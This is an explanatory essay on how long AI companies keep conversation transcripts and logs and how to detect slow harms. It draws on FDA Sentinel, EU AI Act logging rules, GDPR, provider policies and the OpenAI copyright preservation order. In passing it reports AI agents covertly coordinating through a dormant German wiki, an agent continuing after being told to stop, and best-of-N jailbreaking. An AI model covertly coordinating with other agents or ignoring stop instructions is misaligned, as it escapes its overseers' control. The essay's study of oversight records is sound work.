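Matching records helps investigators explain a single event. To find out whether a harm is more common than it should be, they often need totals from many organisations. Drug regulators can get such totals without copying everyone's medical records into one place.

In 2007 the US Congress told the FDA to build a monitoring system with data on 100 million people by July 2012. The FDA met that target with a pilot called Mini-Sentinel, which became the Sentinel System. Insurers and healthcare organisations keep their own data but arrange it in a common format, so that a prescription or a hospital admission looks the same everywhere. To answer a question, a coordinating centre writes one program and sends it to all of them. Each organisation runs the program on its own computers and normally returns only totals, which the centre combines.

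One early query concerned dabigatran, a blood thinner approved in 2010. The FDA had received many reports of serious bleeding, but it could not tell from them whether the drug caused more bleeding than warfarin, the older alternative. Doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding, so they had less reason to report it. Mini-Sentinel compared hospital admissions among new users of each drug. In November 2012 the FDA announced that the rate of bleeding in the gut or brain was 1.8 to 2.6 times as high with warfarin, contrary to the impression the reports had given.

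The quick answer was only partly right because it was barely adjusted for differences between the patients who took each drug. In 2015 Graham, who had led the Kaiser study of rofecoxib, and colleagues compared about 134,000 similar patients in the US insurance scheme for older people. Those on dabigatran had about two-thirds fewer brain bleeds than those on warfarin, but 28% more serious bleeds in the gut. Even in a very large network, simple totals can mislead if the groups being compared differ.

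Sentinel also has gaps that adding more patients would not fill. Insurance claims are written for billing, so they often lack test results, smoking habits and the severity of an illness. A painkiller bought without a prescription usually leaves no claim at all. Someone who changes insurer may disappear from one organisation's data and reappear in another's as a new person, which makes slow harm especially hard to follow. The FDA can order a manufacturer to carry out a safety study only if existing reports and the monitoring system would not be enough to answer the question, and it has ordered such studies for many drugs.

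### What an AI version would need

An AI network could ask pharmacies, hospitals and AI providers to count, for each month and model snapshot, the conversations about paracetamol doses and the answers in them that recommended taking doses less than four hours apart. Each organisation would share only these counts and keep the conversations on its own servers.

Small organisations could gain a lot by combining their records. With perfect labels and a known normal rate, 33 customers with 50,000 conversations a month each could together detect in one month a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 faults per 10,000 conversations. Each would need 33 months to detect it alone. They would all have to use the same snapshot names, or the combined figures would mix different versions.

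Shared definitions are harder to achieve for AI conversations than in medicine. Hospitals and insurers already attach standard codes to diagnoses for billing, but conversations have no such codes. Each organisation would have to run the same classifier, and its error rate might vary between organisations. For example, it could raise more false alarms on a hospital's abbreviated notes than on a pharmacy's plain questions, and the coordinator might mistake this for a difference in harm. Each organisation would therefore need people to label a sample of its own conversations so that it could measure the classifier's error rate on them.

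Privacy rules could also hide a rare harm. A count of one or two may identify somebody, so organisations often withhold small counts. If 50 organisations each had two cases and withheld any count below five, the coordinator would see none of the 100 cases.

Secure aggregation lets a coordinator total the organisations' counts without learning any individual count. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have 2, 1 and 4 cases. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 50 for A and B, 30 for A and C, and 20 for B and C, then A sends 2 + 50 + 30 = 82, B sends 1 − 50 + 20 = −29, and C sends 4 − 30 − 20 = −46. The coordinator cannot work out any hospital's count from these figures, but they add up to 7, the correct total. But the coordinator also can't see that C had most of the cases, which might have been the best clue to the cause.

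The most serious obstacle is probably who would hold the data. The insurers in Sentinel don't make the drugs they report on, but an AI provider would be supplying evidence against its own product. It might fear lawsuits, or that competitors would learn how many customers it has. Business customers have less reason to hide a fault in another company's model, so they may be better partners, although those with zero data retention agreements would have to keep their own transcripts.

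The coordinator would also need to be independent of the providers. David Krueger, an AI researcher quoted by Nolan, argues that groups such as METR depend on the labs' goodwill for access and have to consider how much scrutiny they can apply without losing it. A coordinator with guaranteed funding and a legal right to send queries would not have that problem. It would still have to limit its queries, because someone who can request any number of totals can subtract one from another and expose an individual.

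Totals alone could not have resolved the Medicare dispute, which depended on what one agent did on one server. They also can't be used to track a person who moves between chatbots. That tracking would require either a common identifier across companies, which would be a serious privacy risk, or people who agree to share their histories from every chatbot they use.

### Reports from users and bystanders

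Someone has to think of a question before a network like Sentinel can be used to answer it. For dabigatran, reports prompted the question. In 2025, Dai and colleagues proposed a similar starting point for AI, which they call aggregated individual reporting. People who believe an AI system has harmed them describe what happened, an administrator looks for patterns as reports accumulate, and certain patterns trigger action decided in advance. The administrator could be the provider, a business customer or an outside body such as a government agency.

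Existing incident databases mostly collect news stories about many different systems. They can be used to count stories by type, but they rarely contain enough similar reports about one product to show how it fails. Their entries may also be unreliable. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a shared register, dates the wiki activity to spring 2024, two years too early. Anyone who relied on that date would search transcripts from the wrong year.

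Some evidence suggests that informal reports can reveal gradual change. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, and researchers could have spotted this almost as it happened. But researchers could not tell from the posts how common such use was or whether the new model had caused the growth. Answering those questions required usage data that only OpenAI had.

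Reports would be more useful if people could attach the conversation. Dai and colleagues' example for ChatGPT includes the transcript and the user's own notes. A user who reports liver damage and attaches the painkiller advice supplies the outcome, which a provider's records usually lack, together with the answer. If the report also included the response ID, the provider could look up the snapshot and search for similar answers to other people. Because the user would have chosen to link the two, nobody would have to match medical records to conversations without consent.

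A shared body could also take reports from people who never used the system. DSEwiki's moderator noticed the strange edits in June, about two months before Von Arx and Slade Byrd found them. One complaint about spam on an old wiki would probably not have led to an investigation, but similar complaints from several unrelated sites, all with traffic from Azure and account names mentioning OpenAI, would have given the body good reason to ask the company to check its transcripts.

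## What must be kept or deleted now

When a site owner complains about an agent, the AI company can check only the transcripts it still has. Some laws set a minimum time for keeping records, and others require companies to delete personal data. For most chatbot conversations, though, how long companies keep them depends on company policy and contracts with customers.

### The EU's six-month minimum

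The EU AI Act sets a minimum retention period for logs from high-risk systems, a category that depends mainly on what people use a system for. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work, for the logs under their control. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

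Article 12 requires these logs to record events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but they need not be transcripts. It lists exact fields only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those systems must log when each use started and ended, which database they searched, which input led to a match and who checked the result. A company whose software scores job applicants might argue that logging the time, the software version and the score is enough. An investigator who wanted to know why an applicant had scored badly would also need the CV and the model's answer.

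The logs support two other duties. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Article 73 requires it to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Because these deadlines run from awareness, a provider would still have to report a harm discovered after three years, even though it could lawfully have deleted the relevant logs long before.

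Article 73 also requires the provider to tell the authorities before it alters the system during an investigation in any way that could affect a later study of the causes. That would help preserve the original model snapshot, but only if the provider still has it when somebody notices the incident.

Suppose a recruitment company updates its software in March 2028, and the new version marks down people who have taken career breaks. A trade union notices in November. If the company keeps its logs for six months, they go back only to May, so they show the fault in every month but not that it began with the update. Anthropic's January 2026 incident took about seven months to find, which is also longer than the six-month minimum. A regulator could argue that slow harm makes a longer period "appropriate", but the Act contains no method for deciding how long it should be.

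Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation, including the monitoring plan, for much longer, until ten years after the system goes on the market. An inspector in year five could therefore read how the company planned to look for harm but might find no logs from the first four years. European drug companies, by contrast, must keep the safety data itself for at least ten years after a medicine's authorisation ends.

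### Which systems the Act covers, and when

None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
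| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool released in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Companies and regulators may well disagree about whether replacing the tool's language model counts as a significant design change.

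The postponement formally covers the logging articles but not the chapter on serious incidents. However, it also covers the article that defines high-risk systems, so the duty to report incidents probably has little practical effect before the same dates. The Commission was required to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026, but now only has to publish guidance with a template by September 2027.

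An ordinary chatbot falls outside the logging rules, even if millions of people ask it about medicines, because general conversation is not a listed high-risk use. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of listed uses. The pharmacy chain's assistant would probably fall outside the rules too, unless its maker intended it for a medical purpose that made it a medical device. If a company repurposed a general chatbot to rank job applicants, the Act would treat that company as the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duty to keep logs.

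Testing before release is also exempt unless it takes place in real-world conditions. At least two of the four incidents that Anthropic found in its test records involved versions it never released, so a rule for products on the market might not have required the company to keep those records.

The amendment did create one power that could apply to ordinary chatbots. The European Union's AI Office can order a company to retain all data needed to assess whether it is complying with the Act. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include ChatGPT and Claude. Such an order could stop a provider from deleting evidence once an investigation was likely, but it could not recover transcripts already deleted. The Office has five years after an infringement to fine a company, ten times the minimum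 period for keeping logs.

### Other minimum periods

China's Cybersecurity Law also requires companies that run networks to keep network logs for at least six months. Under China's 2025 rules on labelling AI-generated content, a provider that supplies content without a visible label at a user's request must keep logs identifying the recipient for at least six months. These logs can help establish who used a service and when, but neither rule requires companies to keep the full text of every conversation.

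California's employment regulations set a much longer period. Since October 2025, they have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, including the applicant information that went into the system and the results that came out. If rejected applicants noticed a pattern after two years, the employer should still have the evidence. The rule covers only employment, so, like the EU logging rules, it doesn't apply to a chatbot's advice on painkillers.

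### Pressure to delete

Under the storage limitation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. The GDPR sets no standard number of days. A provider that wants to keep conversations for two years has to explain what it will do with them and why a shorter period, a smaller sample or less detailed data would not work. Comparing each new model with a random sample from the last two years is a much better reason than possibly wanting to search the conversations one day, because it is a specific task that needs old text.

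The GDPR permits longer storage for scientific research and statistics if the organisation adds safeguards. Replacing names with codes is one safeguard, but the data remain personal if the provider can still link the codes to people. Truly anonymous counts are exempt. These rules favour derived data over transcripts, and a company could lawfully keep monthly totals forever while deleting all the records needed to find a new kind of fault.

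People can also ask a company to erase their data when the company no longer needs it or when they withdraw the consent on which the company relied. Exceptions include legal claims and research that erasure would seriously impair. Deletion could easily bias the remaining records. Suppose one in ten of all users deletes old chats, but half of those who have been through a delusional spiral do. Spirals would then be only a little over half as common in the remaining histories as in the full set.

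The AI Act leaves these rights in place and takes the same approach in one of its own rules. Companies may, under strict conditions, process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias in an AI system. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or sooner if its retention period ends. Deletion protects the people concerned, but if the correction later turns out to have failed for one group, nobody can repeat the original analysis.

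Business customers also push AI companies to keep less, through zero data retention contracts. A law firm or hospital may have promised its own clients that no outside company will store their documents. OpenAI lets approved customers keep their prompts and answers out of its monitoring logs, with exceptions. If a classifier flags an image as possible child sexual abuse, the company keeps the image for human review. Under its policy as of November 2026, OpenAI may also withdraw zero retention for specific customers and models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, but it must notify the customer in advance.

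### What companies keep

Ordinary consumer chats often last as long as users leave them in their accounts. In *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic promises to remove deleted chats from its back-end systems within 30 days. AI News reports that Anthropic keeps conversations for five years if users allow training on them. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets a standard storage limit of 30 days for companies that use Claude through its programming interface (API). Some of OpenAI's customers can set the storage period themselves, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*.

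The table compares the standard retention periods that apply without a special contract. The Google, Microsoft and ChatGPT entries date from 2025, and the companies may have changed their terms since.

| Record | Provider | Standard period | Policy as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Anthropic | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them | July 2026 |
| Consumer chats, with training allowed | Anthropic, as reported by AI News | Five years | 2025 |
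| Consumer chats | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them | 2025 |
| Consumer chats | Google (Gemini app) | 18 months by default, or up to 72 hours with activity saving off | 2025 |
| Consumer chats | Microsoft (Copilot) | 18 months by default | 2025 |
| Business API | Anthropic | Up to 30 days | June 2026 |
| Business API | OpenAI | Up to 30 days in monitoring logs | November 2026 |
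| Business API | Google (Gemini) | 55 days for abuse monitoring | 2025 |
| Business API | Microsoft (Azure OpenAI) | Up to 30 days for abuse monitoring | 2025 |
| Flagged consumer chats | Anthropic | Up to two years | June 2026 |
| Flagged API content | OpenAI | Longer than 30 days if reasonably necessary to prevent harm | November 2026 |
| Consumer chats read by human reviewers | Google (Gemini app) | Up to three years | 2025 |
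| Safety scores of flagged chats | Anthropic | Up to seven years | June 2026 |
| Classifier outputs in API logs | OpenAI | Up to 30 days | November 2026 |

The 30-day limits for business access are too short for a complaint that arrives after two months. If the pharmacy chain's customers had complained in May about advice from March, the provider would normally have deleted its copy of the records, and the investigation would have depended on what the chain had stored.

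Anthropic's longest retention periods apply to conversations that a classifier has flagged as breaking the company's rules. That makes sense for pursuing people who misuse the product, but it helps much less with detecting an unnoticed fault, which the classifier would probably not have flagged. After two years, Anthropic may also have deleted a conversation's text but kept its scores, so nobody could check whether the classifier had been right.

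Anthropic also keeps data for five years when a user submits feedback, which is how Sharma and colleagues could study conversations from late 2024.

### Thirty days for the most capable models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data storage for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Business customers with zero data retention had to turn storage on to use either one, but could keep zero retention for other Claude models. The two products share one underlying model, and Fable has extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology.

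Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. A filter that examined each version and then deleted it could miss the attack. State espionage and data extortion can also involve many requests that look harmless on their own. This argument resembles the case for keeping records to detect diffuse harm, but it concerns people who misuse a model over days or weeks rather than a model that gradually misleads its users.

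By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* notes that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years.

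Customers objected quickly. Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule (TechRepublic, *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*, 2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on private puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because the puzzles would have been stored (*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*).

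Banks had a more practical problem, because a business that lets another company hold its data may have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Some of Anthropic's customers also have strict rules about who may read certain material, including drug safety reports.

The GDPR does not forbid storing data for thirty days when there is a justified security purpose. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) therefore seems to overstate the problem in reporting that banks, hospitals and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data would breach the GDPR and other privacy rules. Professional secrecy and existing contracts were probably bigger obstacles for many of these firms.

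In its August risk report, quoted in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and that it could lose business if competitors did not follow. On 19 August, OpenAI, its main competitor, promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to continue zero retention and previewed a system for finding patterns across requests. On 1 September, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

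Both companies want the text to stay in storage that the customer controls, where automated systems can scan it. OpenAI would receive only the type and severity of a suspected problem, while the customer would get the full alert. Under Anthropic's system, alerts go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review the content. OpenAI also offers a version in which it stores the text but the customer holds the encryption keys. In these arrangements, "zero retention" means the provider has no readable copy, although a copy exists.

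As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default retention period for these models and their successors. Eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention for internal applications while the new system rolls out. On Amazon's cloud service, this option lasts until 31 December 2026, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*.

A 30-day window can reveal a burst of attacks but is poorly suited to detecting gradual change. If a fault became 5% more common every month, it would be only about 2.5% more common in the second half of the window than in the first, and detecting that difference would take a very large number of conversations. Over a year the fault would become 80% more common, but a provider that had deleted the first eleven months of text could not see the rise in the text that remained.

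Customer-held storage could help if customers kept the text for longer than the safety system needs. An investigator with a new suspicion would then have to ask each customer to search its stored text, much as the FDA sends its questions to the insurers in Sentinel. The safety systems mainly check for misuse, though OpenAI gives the example of an agent that continues after being told to stop.

### The court order to keep everything

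On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve, until further notice, all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered nearly all ChatGPT conversations, including those that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. They argued that people who used it to get around paywalls might be especially likely to delete their chats.

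The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as API customers without zero retention. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or zero-retention API customers, for whom OpenAI had no data to preserve. OpenAI objected that the order was far too broad and forced it to break its promise to remove deleted chats within 30 days. District judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June. OpenAI stored the preserved data separately and limited access to a small legal and security team.

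OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, under an agreement that the court approved in October. The agreement made exceptions for certain accounts that the publishers had identified. OpenAI also had to keep the data it had already set aside, so a user who had deleted a conversation in June still could not make the company erase it.

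The parties also fought over a random sample of 20 million consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI had agreed to prepare the sample and remove identifying details, but then proposed to search it itself and hand over only the relevant chats. It said more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. The publishers wanted the whole sample so that they could also study how often ChatGPT did not reproduce their work. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Conversations are hard to de-identify, so privacy also depended on the court's limits on who could read the files.

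The order to keep everything may have added little to this sample. It saved only conversations that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted after May 2025, and the sample's conversations were already at least five months old by then. If the sample were spread evenly over its two years, it would contain about 830,000 conversations a month. Two months of it would be about enough to detect a rise in a fault's rate from 1.0 to 1.2 per 10,000 conversations, if the labels were perfect and the normal rate were known.

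## Choosing what to keep and for how long

The old conversations in the publishers' lawsuit still existed mainly because users had left them in their accounts. A company that wants to investigate slow faults has to choose a retention period deliberately. It can start from the rule that a record must be kept for longer than the detection lag plus the time an investigation takes.

### How long is long enough

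Suppose a fault occurs for the first time, somebody discovers it after a lag L, and the investigation then takes a time I. The first faulty record has to last until the investigation ends, so the retention period R must satisfy

R ≥ L + I

Investigators usually also want records from before the fault began. If they need a baseline of length B, the minimum becomes B + L + I. METR will be able to make this comparison to some extent when it investigates the four incidents at Anthropic, because Anthropic (2026) agreed to share transcripts from outside the incident period.

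The table applies the rule to AI cases with known dates, allowing two months for each investigation and no baseline. The last three columns show what would have remained at the end of the investigation if the company had deleted everything on schedule.

| Case and record | Lag | Lag plus two months | 30-day limit | Six-month limit | One-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal: OpenAI's transcript of the run | Just under 2 months | 4 months | Lost | Kept | Kept |
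| German wiki: OpenAI's transcripts of the runs | About 3 months | 5 months | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Anthropic's April incidents: test transcripts | About 3 months | 5 months | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Anthropic's January incident: test transcript | About 7 months | 9 months | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Anthropic's contractor platforms: text | 11 months | 13 months | Lost | Last 4 months kept | Last 10 months kept |
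| Anthropic's contractor platforms: safety flags | 11 months | 13 months | Never recorded | Never recorded | Never recorded |

A thirty-day retention period would have saved none of the relevant records. Six months would have been enough for the lags of two or three months, but only if the investigators worked quickly. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and was still publishing its analysis in September. Its agreement with METR runs for an initial eight weeks, which both sides can extend. If the work took four months in all, a transcript from April kept for six months would expire before the investigation ended.

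No retention period could have preserved the flags from the eleven-month gap, because the software never recorded them. The text did exist, and on a six-month schedule Anthropic would still have had the last six months of it when the gap ended in April 2026. Text from the summer of 2025 would already have expired, so nobody could have checked what contractors had asked for then. Two more months of text would have expired while staff were investigating.

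The lag also depends on whose discovery counts. Willison dates the first posts on the German wiki to 24 May and the moderator's first clean-up to 2 June, nine days later. But the moderator saw what looked like spam and had no access to OpenAI's transcripts. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that OpenAI officials knew about the activity weeks before the public did. The table uses the outside researchers' discovery in late August because no one outside OpenAI could ask it to check its records before then.

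These cases come from test transcripts, contractors' chats and other records, but none involved an ordinary customer's conversation, and the harm did not build up gradually. A subtle fault in customers' conversations could easily take longer to find. For the withdrawn drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch to the first published report of harm was four years.

### The cases nobody has found yet

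A list of discovered cases also makes lags look shorter than they are. A fault that takes three years to find cannot appear on a list of faults found within two years of a product's launch. Statisticians call this right truncation, meaning that the sample includes only cases discovered by the date of the count.

Suppose one new fault begins on the first day of each month from January to December. The six that begin in January, March, May and so on take two months to find, and the other six take ten, so the true average lag is six months.

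In mid-January of the next year, somebody counts the faults discovered so far. The count includes all six quick faults but only one slow one, which began in February and was discovered in December. The average lag of these seven faults is 22 ÷ 7, or about 3.1 months. A company relying on this figure might think six months' retention was generous, but it would lose the first records of half of all the faults before anyone looked for them.

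A partial correction is to give more weight to cases that had little chance of appearing on the list. A ten-month fault could be on the list by mid-January only if it began in the first three months of the year, so each one counts as four. A two-month fault could have begun in any of eleven months out of twelve, so it counts as about 1.1. The weighted average is 5.0 months, which is much closer to the truth. But this correction depends on faults beginning at a steady rate, and it can't account for faults that take longer to find than the whole period of observation, because none of them are on the list.

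The same thing happened with Anthropic's incidents. In July the longest known lag was about three months, but a few weeks later the fourth incident raised it to seven months.

A company that deletes its transcripts after 30 days will rarely be able to trace a fault back further than that, so its list of known cases will include almost no faults that began long before they were discovered. Its managers could then cite that list as evidence that 30 days is enough. A company should therefore keep at least a small sample of transcripts for much longer than its known cases seem to require.

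### What each option allows and exposes

There are alternatives to keeping every record for longer. The main ones differ in whose privacy they put at risk and in what investigators can ask later.

| What the company keeps | What it allows later | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Full text for everyone | Almost any new question, including who was affected | Everyone's conversations |
| Full text for a random panel of people | New questions about fairly common faults, and changes in one person over time | The whole history of a few people |
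| Flagged text only | Closer study of problems the classifier already catches | Some of the most sensitive conversations, including those flagged by mistake |
| Derived data only | Trends in whatever the company chose to measure | Less detail, though a label such as "suicidal" is sensitive too |
| Aggregate summaries | Broad changes in how people use the product | Usually little about any one person |

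Aggregate summaries are attractive because a company could keep them for decades or publish them. The best-documented system for producing them is Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions are to leave out private details.
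2. Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers. An algorithm then sorts the answers into groups.
3. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads examples from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary contains private information.
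6. The system arranges thousands of small groups under a few dozen broad headings, which analysts can explore on a map.

Tamkin and colleagues tested this on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a separate check on 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private information. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so at that rate ten million conversations a day would cost about $4,900 daily.

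Clio can reveal patterns that are invisible in any one conversation. For example, it found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam network. Anthropic uses a less private version of Clio for safety work like this. This version omits the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace its results back to accounts.

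Clio would probably miss the painkiller fault. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 would appear about 25 times. Even if Clio put all 25 in a group of their own, a minimum group size of 50 would remove that group. More likely, Clio would put the faulty answers in a large group called something like "questions about medicines", because the users had asked the same thing as everyone else. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, cannot prove that a behaviour is absent, and does not show what people did after the conversation.

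The 94% figure also applies only to topics. Anthropic warns that it did not validate the system for judging a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state, which are what investigators of slow harm would most want to measure. The system tends to describe groups too negatively, so it may label ordinary agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. If a group about emotional support grew by 10% from one month to the next, the cause might be a real change or just a different grouping of the conversations.

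To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends fixed categories instead. These categories make one month comparable with the next, but someone has to choose them in advance.

### Why today's labels cannot answer next year's question

Suppose a company labels every conversation by topic, tone and safety, then deletes the text. One customer asks about paracetamol and the assistant says to wait four hours between doses. Another asks the same question and the assistant says three. Both conversations get the labels "medicines", "polite" and "safe". A year later, somebody wonders whether the assistant has been giving the wrong interval. The two records are identical, so no analysis of them can distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

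Storing the number of hours in every answer about doses would work in this case, but the next problem might be that the assistant discourages people from seeing a doctor, and detecting that would need a different label.

A label can also be wrong from the start. Anthropic (2026) found that a badly worded question could miscategorize conversations, and that the error was hard to catch because nobody could read the text. It removed all the answers to one of the Oxford team's questions for this reason. Researchers can correct such a mistake by rewording the question and running it again, but only while the conversations still exist.

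### An illustration: a service with 100 million users

A company can reduce these losses by keeping different records for different periods. Noori and colleagues designed MedLog to allow this. One of their pilots, which ran for 244 days in New York, showed that a model predicting patients' attendance did worse during severe weather. A 30-day log would probably have included too few storms to reveal this.

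The following scheme is an illustration with invented figures, not any company's policy. It assumes a consumer chatbot with 100 million users who each have ten conversations a month, or a billion a month in total. At 10 kilobytes per conversation, a year of text would take up about 120 terabytes, which would fit on a handful of large hard disks. The main drawback of keeping everything is therefore the loss of privacy rather than the storage needed, although long agent runs would take up much more space.

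| Record | Volume | Period | Who may open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily usage counts by model snapshot and country | Very small | No limit | Any analyst or outside researcher |
| Labels and technical codes for every conversation, with a user code that changes monthly | 1 billion rows a month | 3 years | Analysts who have no access to text |
| Full text for everyone | 1 billion conversations | 30 days | Automated scanners, and reviewers if a scanner flags something |
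| Random 0.2% of conversations, with technical context but no user code | 2 million a month, 48 million in total | 2 years | Approved investigators with a stated question |
| Linked histories of 100,000 consenting people | 1 million a month, 36 million in total | 3 years | Approved investigators, if an outside trustee agrees |
| Flagged text, assuming 1 conversation in 1,000 | 1 million a month, 24 million in total | 2 years | Safety reviewers |
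| Transcripts of the company's own tests and internal agents | Varies | 3 years | Safety staff and outside auditors |
| Model snapshots, system prompts and saved documents | Varies | As long as any record that refers to them | Approved investigators |

At any time, the company would hold about 1.1 billion customer conversations, of which only about 108 million would be more than a month old. If it kept everyone's text for a year, it would hold 12 billion.

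With perfect labels and a known normal rate, one month of the random sample is enough to detect a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 faults per 10,000 conversations. If the company has to estimate the normal rate from old text, it needs about two months of the sample from before the rise and about two months from after it.

The panel is for harm that accumulates in one person. With 100,000 members, it should include about 100 people affected by a harm that reaches one user in 1,000. For much rarer harms, such as delusional spirals, the company would still depend mainly on complaints and outside reports.

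The company's own test transcripts have a long retention period because they contain little customer data and because most of the known lags come from records like these. Three years would have covered even the eleven-month gap and left plenty of time for a baseline.

The scheme also needs a rule that suspends deletion. It could apply as soon as a monthly test raises an alarm, several people independently report the same fault, an outside organisation complains about an agent, or another company discloses a similar incident. A named official outside the product team would then have one working day to stop the deletion of matching records. The official would also keep a random set of unaffected conversations from the same dates to give investigators a comparison group. The suspension would end after 90 days unless an independent reviewer renewed it.

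With such a rule, ordinary retention only has to cover the baseline, the detection lag and the day it takes to stop deletion, not the investigation. The suspension would also be much narrower than the one the 2025 court order imposed on OpenAI.

Suppose the painkiller fault begins on 1 March, affects one conversation in 10,000 and triggers an alarm on 1 September. The company still has the text of every conversation from August, including about 100,000 faulty answers, so it can contact the users who received them. The random sample contains about 200 faulty answers from each earlier month since March and none from February, which is enough to date the start to within a day or two and look for a cause. But the company has deleted the text of about half a million other faulty answers from March to July, so it cannot identify the people who received them and would have to warn all its users.

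The company could extend the full-text period to six months so that it could contact those half a million people, but it would then hold six billion conversations at any time. Many users might accept the longer period for a fault serious enough to destroy someone's liver, but the company has to set the period before anyone knows what the fault will be.

### The case against long storage

Once a company successfully deletes a conversation, nobody can steal it or demand it, whereas the safeguards on a stored conversation have to work for as long as the company keeps it.

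Even a company with strong security can lose control of who has access to its systems. The Next Web reports that in 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned about it from an outside tip. The contractors did not reach customer data, but a similar flaw in a store of old conversations could permanently expose illnesses, affairs and business secrets.

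The company could encrypt the stored text and divide the key between itself and an outside trustee, so that a thief would have to break into both. This suits the random sample and the panel, which investigators would open only occasionally. It works much less well for the latest 30 days of text, because automated scanners need to read that continuously. A log of every access, such as the tamper-proof one Anthropic describes for its most capable models, helps to catch employees who misuse their permissions. But it records only access through the official route, so it may miss an intruder who finds another way in.

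Courts present a different problem because they can order both key holders to cooperate. The sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations shows how useful a well-organised collection is to people suing the company. A research panel would be even more useful to them because it would contain complete histories. Members' advance consent to share their conversations with researchers would not stop a judge from ordering the company to share them with someone else. Legislators could protect such panels from lawsuits. Until they do, the only reliable protections are to keep the panel small and delete its records on time.

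Governments can also demand data, sometimes in secret. Companies already pass some users' content to outside bodies for reasons most people would support. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, and 12,614 of them concerned files that matched known abuse images. A government that prosecuted people for their politics or sexuality could search the same kind of archive for evidence against them. Splitting the key between two countries would make this harder, but it would not protect users from a government with power over both key holders, or protect data the company had already handed over.

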